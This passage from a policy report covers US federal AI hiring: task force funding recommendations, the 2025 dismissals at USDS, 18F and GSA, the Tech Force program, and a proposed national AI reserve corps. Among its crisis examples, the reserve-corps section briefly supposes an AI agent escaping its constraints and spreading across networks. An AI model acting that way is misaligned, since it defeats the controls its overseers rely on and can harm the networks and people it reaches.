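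New staff would also need data, software and computing power to build, test or audit AI. About half of the 161 employees in the task force's survey had no access to these, and the same share reported no clear process for requesting them. Over half believed that their organizations did not have the right positions to build, manage or buy AI. The survey averaged fewer than five people per agency, too few to show which agencies were worst off, but it supports NSCAI's earlier warning that poor tools could drive technologists away.

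The first of the task force's ten recommendations concerned funding. Biden's budget for fiscal year 2025 requested $70 million for agencies to promote responsible AI and establish Chief AI Officers. It also included $20 million for AI and technology staff at USDS, $8 million for digital service teams at 11 agencies, $5 million for a technical recruiting team and related work at OPM, and $2 million for the two GSA fellowship programs. The task force also wanted Congress to lift the legal cap on the GSA fund that supported the fellowship programs, because the cap kept them from growing to meet agencies' demand.

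The task force backed OPM's proposal for higher pay limits and suggested that Congress give agencies special hiring and pay powers for AI, similar to those for cybersecurity. Congress had already given DHS such powers for cybersecurity staff, allowing it to create a separate personnel system with salaries closer to the market. The department launched the system in November 2021 and had brought in 189 people by May 2024, from nearly 25,000 applications. Hysen acknowledged that the system had taken too long to start and that early hiring had missed its targets. But by his figures, 94 percent of the staff stayed at least two years, compared with an average of 80 percent in the technology industry. Special pay powers may therefore help more with keeping staff than with hiring them quickly.

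The task force also recommended making the US Digital Corps and other technology talent programs permanent. The Biden administration had created the Digital Corps, and permanent status would let it keep recruiting after its founders left.

For the longer term, the task force proposed an AI scholarship-for-service program, which would pay for students' education in return for a period of government work. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had already authorized NSF to create one and required it to study the need and feasibility first. NSF concluded that the program was needed and feasible. It expected agencies to need 400 to 600 recent AI graduates in 2028 under moderate growth, or 1,200 to 1,900 if the workforce doubled. The gap was clearest at the master's and doctoral levels, because most AI graduates went into the private sector. Staff at five of the 11 colleges and universities where researchers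 conducted interviews said such scholarships would be an important incentive for their students to choose federal work.

NSF proposed scholarships of up to three years in exchange for an equal period of government service after graduation. The program would also fund graduate fellowships and help colleges expand their AI teaching, for which they were struggling to hire and keep faculty. NSF modeled it on CyberCorps, an existing scholarship program for cybersecurity students, and suggested starting with students who combined AI and cybersecurity. A student who received a three-year scholarship in the fall of 2025 would not be ready to join an agency until 2028.

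## What happened to the people and the hiring tools after January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, by signing Executive Order 14148. That ended the task force's mandate and agencies' duties under section 10.2. It did not dismiss any of the people the agencies had hired. It also did not cancel the hiring authorities OPM had granted, because OPM's power to grant them comes from federal law.

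The direct hire authority for AI jobs was still in force in August 2026, when OPM listed it with its original 2028 end date and still described it as being "in support of EO 14110." In *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton (2025) had reminded agencies that they could use it.

The Schedule A authority for temporary support staff is less certain. Government Executive (2024) reported that it was also set to last through 2028 and covered jobs such as assessing an agency's AI capacity or bringing technical staff on board. An agency might still be able to justify such a job, but much of the work the authority was meant for ended with the order.

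### Why recent hires were easy to dismiss

New federal employees usually serve a probationary period, during which they have limited rights to appeal a dismissal. For direct hires it lasts a year, unless earlier federal service counts toward it. Most people who had taken permanent AI jobs since late January 2024 were therefore still on probation when Trump took office. Fellows and term employees had fixed end dates. The 21 Presidential Innovation Fellows who started in March 2024 were due to finish in March 2025 regardless of the change in administration.

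On the first day of the new administration, OPM told agencies to collect the names of their probationary employees. In February, GSA began dismissing people from its technology division, which ran both fellowship programs. Employees put the number at 100 or more (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA to cut at least 100 employees, feds inside the agency say*, 2025). They said they could see no pattern in who was chosen and that supervisors had no say. Some of those affected had worked in government for years but had recently changed jobs. GSA said it was helping to "right size the federal workforce" and following OPM's instructions on probationary staff.

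Courts reversed some of the dismissals, at least temporarily. In March, GSA withdrew terminations of probationary employees under a court order and put those employees on administrative leave, according to Government Executive (2025). Judge William Alsup separately ordered six other agencies to reinstate people, but the Supreme Court blocked that order on April 8. Alsup later ruled that the government must tell each dismissed employee that OPM had directed the firing and that poor performance was not the reason. He did not require agencies to offer the jobs back, and the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found that only some had rehired people during the litigation.

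### What became of each program

Trump turned USDS into the US DOGE Service on his first day. On February 14, the service dismissed about 50 people, one of them estimated. The email, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed* (2025), cited "restructuring and changes to USDS's mission." More than 20 others resigned later that month, refusing to help "dismantle critical public services," according to WHYY's *Federal technology staffers resign rather than help Musk and DOGE*. Together, the dismissals and resignations equaled about a third of USDS's 2024 staff. In Scripps News' *Inside DOGE's 'hostile takeover' of the US Digital Service*, current and former employees said long-running projects had come to a halt.

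Few of these people could have been surge recruits, since USDS had planned only eight AI hires by August 2024. The loss of experience probably hurt AI hiring more, because USDS had developed the expert-led assessments and helped other agencies recruit.

GSA closed 18F in March 2025. *Trump shutters Obama-era tech office*, in Accounting Today, quotes a statement attributing the decision to "the top levels of leadership" in the administration and GSA. Musk had already posted that the group had been "deleted." GSA had withdrawn at least one employee's earlier probationary dismissal, but that employee lost the job again in the closure. GSA told FedScoop that the closure affected none of its other technology programs, though it had already dismissed fellows in February. The whole technology division had lost 67 percent of its staff since January 2025, according to an inspector general's finding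 cited in *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order*.

Both fellowship programs survived. GSA announced a new class of Presidential Innovation Fellows in April 2026, and the US Digital Corps graduated its largest class that summer.

The DHS AI Corps was very vulnerable to dismissals. Its first members had started around June 2024, so anyone new to government was still on probation in January 2025. Bennett did not break down the departures by program, and it is unclear how many of the corps' 30 or more members stayed.

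On February 21, Frazier (2025) wrote in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* about a plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, the parent agency of the AI Safety Institute. Axios had reported that the dismissals might "gut" the institute, but these were announced cuts, not confirmed ones. The 497 included probationary staff across NIST, some of whom worked on semiconductor subsidies, so Frazier's later reference to "500 AI experts" overstates the threat to AI work.

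Frazier anticipated the argument that removing cautious staff would speed up AI progress. He answered that NIST carries out policies set elsewhere and that the administration would need NIST's technical staff for its own plans. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

### How many stayed

The best-known estimate of the losses comes from Quirarte, who told Bennett in April 2025 that about 10 percent of the roughly 250 AI experts she had helped hire were still in the federal government. Other former officials blamed the losses on the firing of probationary and term employees, the takeover of USDS and the closure of 18F.

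Quirarte knew the recruits, but she had resigned 23 days into the new administration and was estimating from outside. Her figure also combines dismissals with resignations and fellowships that ended on schedule. The White House and OMB did not respond to Bennett's questions.

The Digital Corps gives some reason to think the 10 percent figure is too low or was true only for a while. GSA welcomed a class of 70 fellows in 2024, more than 40 of them for AI-related projects, and 71 fellows graduated two years later. The program's director reported in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026) that 87 percent of the graduates were continuing in full-time government jobs. Some graduates may have come from other classes, but the total would hardly be so high unless many of the 2024 fellows had stayed or returned. Ten percent of 250 is 25 people, and this program's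 AI fellows alone could have exceeded that. Quirarte may have counted fellows on administrative leave as gone.

Official data cannot fully show how many of the people hired for AI work have left the government. MeriTalk cited a Pew Research Center count of 348,219 people who left federal employment in 2025, shrinking the workforce by 10.3 percent. Nearly 20,000 technology employees left their roles that year, according to OPM data in Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). But OPM had chosen not to create a separate job series for AI, so departures by occupation do not show which IT specialists worked on it. Agencies must enter the code BAJ in the personnel record of anyone they hire under the AI authority, so OPM could check how many of those people remain. That count would leave out everyone hired by another route.

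The administration defended the cuts as a whole and gave no separate reason for letting AI specialists go. White House spokesperson Davis Ingle cited a "clear mandate to eliminate waste, fraud, and abuse." Any savings were not visible in total spending. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring* reports that the government spent more in 2025 than in the year before. Scott Kupor, who became OPM director in July 2025, conceded in the same article that "we probably have some skills that we now need to hire back."

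### New instructions to recruit

The administration began asking for AI specialists while agencies were still losing them. On April 3, 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced Biden's policy on how agencies use AI. In it, OMB Director Russell Vought told agencies to look for people with "demonstrated operational experience in designing, deploying, and scaling AI systems." The talent surge had been broader, covering AI-enabling roles as well. Mulligan, who had left government by then, expected the dismissals to make candidates "think twice" about government work.

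In July, the White House released its AI Action Plan, which GAO described as a set of recommended actions for agencies. The plan proposed a talent exchange so that an agency short of data scientists or software engineers could quickly borrow them from another. The exchange could only move existing specialists between agencies, and the government now had fewer of them. The plan also called for recruiting leading AI researchers to the agencies that evaluate advanced models, and for giving employees access to frontier language models wherever their work could benefit. NSCAI and the task force had both raised complaints about access to tools, which this last proposal addressed.

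### US Tech Force

OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 and planned to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026 for two-year posts in software engineering, AI, data science and related fields. More than 20 technology companies, including OpenAI and Meta, agreed to help recruit and manage the participants, and some would lend their own early-career managers. Most salaries were to fall between about $130,000 and $195,000, at grades GS-13 and GS-14, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*. Those grades are senior for an early-career program, and they let OPM offer better pay without waiting for Congress to raise pay limits.

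Applicants first take a technical assessment, then go through a resume review and a screening interview. Those who pass all three go onto a shared certificate, and agencies may interview them again before making an offer. OPM released the first two certificates in March 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| March | Just under 10,000 applications; 353 software engineering and 201 data candidates on the first two certificates |
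| About April | 163 more candidates, many of them in product management |
| May | About 200 hired, 10 of them at work |
| June | 911 candidates available to agencies; about 60 people at work |
| November 17 | About 500 at work |

Kupor gave the latest figure, 500 engineers, at a conference where he said the program was "going really well," according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That was half the program's target, almost eight months after the original deadline. An OPM spokesperson said the program would reach its goal.

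Finding qualified people took less time than getting them into jobs. By June OPM had nearly enough candidates to meet the target, but only about 60 people had started. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) urged agencies to check OPM's candidate lists before advertising similar jobs and to put a senior official in charge of using them. He named interview panels, funding, security checks and onboarding capacity among the possible causes of delay. Former officials had identified several of the same problems in earlier pooled hiring. The first Tech Force recruits started about five months after applications opened, about as long as recruits waited in the 2021 data science pilot.

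Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, also complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs FedRAMP, the government's security approval program for cloud services, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. GSA temporarily placed him on leave afterward. His complaint suggests that at least some of the hiring took place outside direct hire authority, which waives the preference.

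Tech Force's total of about 500 people in eleven months is twice what the Biden administration reported for the surge's first year, but the surge counted only AI and AI-enabling roles, while Tech Force covers technology jobs in general. Kupor called the 500 "engineers," but 271 of the 911 candidates on OPM's June lists were project managers. Nobody has published how many of the 500 work on AI.

Like Tech Force, the Biden administration used multi-agency job postings and technology recruiting programs, as Newhouse (2026) pointed out in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*. Tech Force centralizes more of the work. Under the surge, agencies did most of their own hiring, and OPM's pooled search for data scientists used lighter screening. Tech Force candidates complete a technical test and an interview before any agency sees their names. OPM eventually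 wants 60 percent of all federal hiring opportunities to use shared certificates. It is also replacing degree and minimum experience requirements for IT specialists with a formal assessment, which continues the skills-based hiring that Biden ordered.

The other large difference is how long people are meant to stay. The surge brought in permanent employees, fellows and temporary staff, while Tech Force posts are all temporary. Participants may look for another government job afterwards, but Kupor expects many to leave for the private sector and presents that as part of the appeal. According to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*, he doubts that young people think in terms of 30- or 40-year government careers. The 500 people at work in November 2026 will all finish their two years before the next president takes office in January 2029. Unless agencies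 persuade them to stay, the new administration will have few of them to dismiss or rely on.

Sam Corcos, the Treasury Department's chief information officer, called the candidates "likely the strongest pool of technical talent ever assembled in government." He said he had already recruited more than 100 of them, but it was unclear whether he meant people who had received offers or people who had started work. In FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*, former federal technologists questioned the program's ties to industry and its focus on early-career staff. They also found it ironic that the administration that had closed 18F was now recruiting technologists.

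The worry about industry involvement is partly justified, because a company that lends managers to an agency may also want to sell it software. The emphasis on early-career workers is partly a response to the age of the workforce, only 7.9 percent of which was under 30 in early 2026. But it does less to replace the senior engineers who left, who would normally train the newcomers.

OPM has continued to expand the effort. It started NASA Force in March 2026, and the Pentagon followed in June with a recruitment track called War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). In August, OPM issued guidance that made technology recruiting central to agencies' staffing plans and set a goal for at least 33 percent of outside hires to be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). The renamed USDS has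 also been hiring, even though Musk's wider DOGE operation has dissolved.

### Proposals for lasting capacity

Tech Force depends on the administration's support, as the talent surge did. The AI Talent Act, which Representative Sara Jacobs introduced in the House on December 10, 2025, would put some of the same methods into law. It would direct OPM to create a central technology and AI talent team to run pooled hiring, share assessments and train agency staff. Agencies could set up their own talent teams, and subject-matter experts could design and run technical tests for particular jobs.

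According to the bill's summary on congress.wiki, standardized screening could put applicants with unusual backgrounds at a disadvantage, and agencies could end up sharing assessments that nobody had validated. OPM can already do much of what the bill describes, and is doing so through Tech Force. A statute would mainly make it harder for a later president to stop the work. It would not protect the people hired, because their probation would stay the same. The bill had not advanced past introduction by May 2026, and it will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

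*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), addressed the separate need to find specialists within days when an AI system causes or worsens a national security crisis. Its examples include a hostile group using an advanced model to speed up cyberattacks and an AI agent escaping its constraints and spreading across networks. The government has some people who could help, including at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but LawAI judged these teams small and overextended. Most of the relevant experts work for AI companies, universities and nonprofit organizations.

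The existing ways to borrow them are too slow, by LawAI's account, and each has a further drawback:

- Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let the government share the cost with the lending organization, but for-profit companies cannot take part.
- Expert and consultant appointments can bring in company staff, who may not do work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work, but the government cannot split the salary with the expert's employer.

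Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. A top secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year, and noncitizens cannot get one. An expert who owns stock in an AI company may also have to resolve a conflict of interest before serving, even for only a few weeks.

LawAI therefore proposed a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear its members in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The main arguments for a reserve over permanent staff are that hundreds of full-time specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and that their knowledge could quickly become outdated once they left the companies building the most advanced systems. NSCAI had also proposed a civilian reserve, but for regular part-time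 work rather than emergencies.

The hardest problem may be getting employers to release people when they are needed. If a company's own model is involved in the crisis, the company will want its best engineers working on it, and LawAI acknowledged that employers might resist lending them. Job protection would help reservists who want to serve, but their employers would still want them at work. Agencies would also need enough permanent technical staff to decide whom to call and to judge the reservists' advice.
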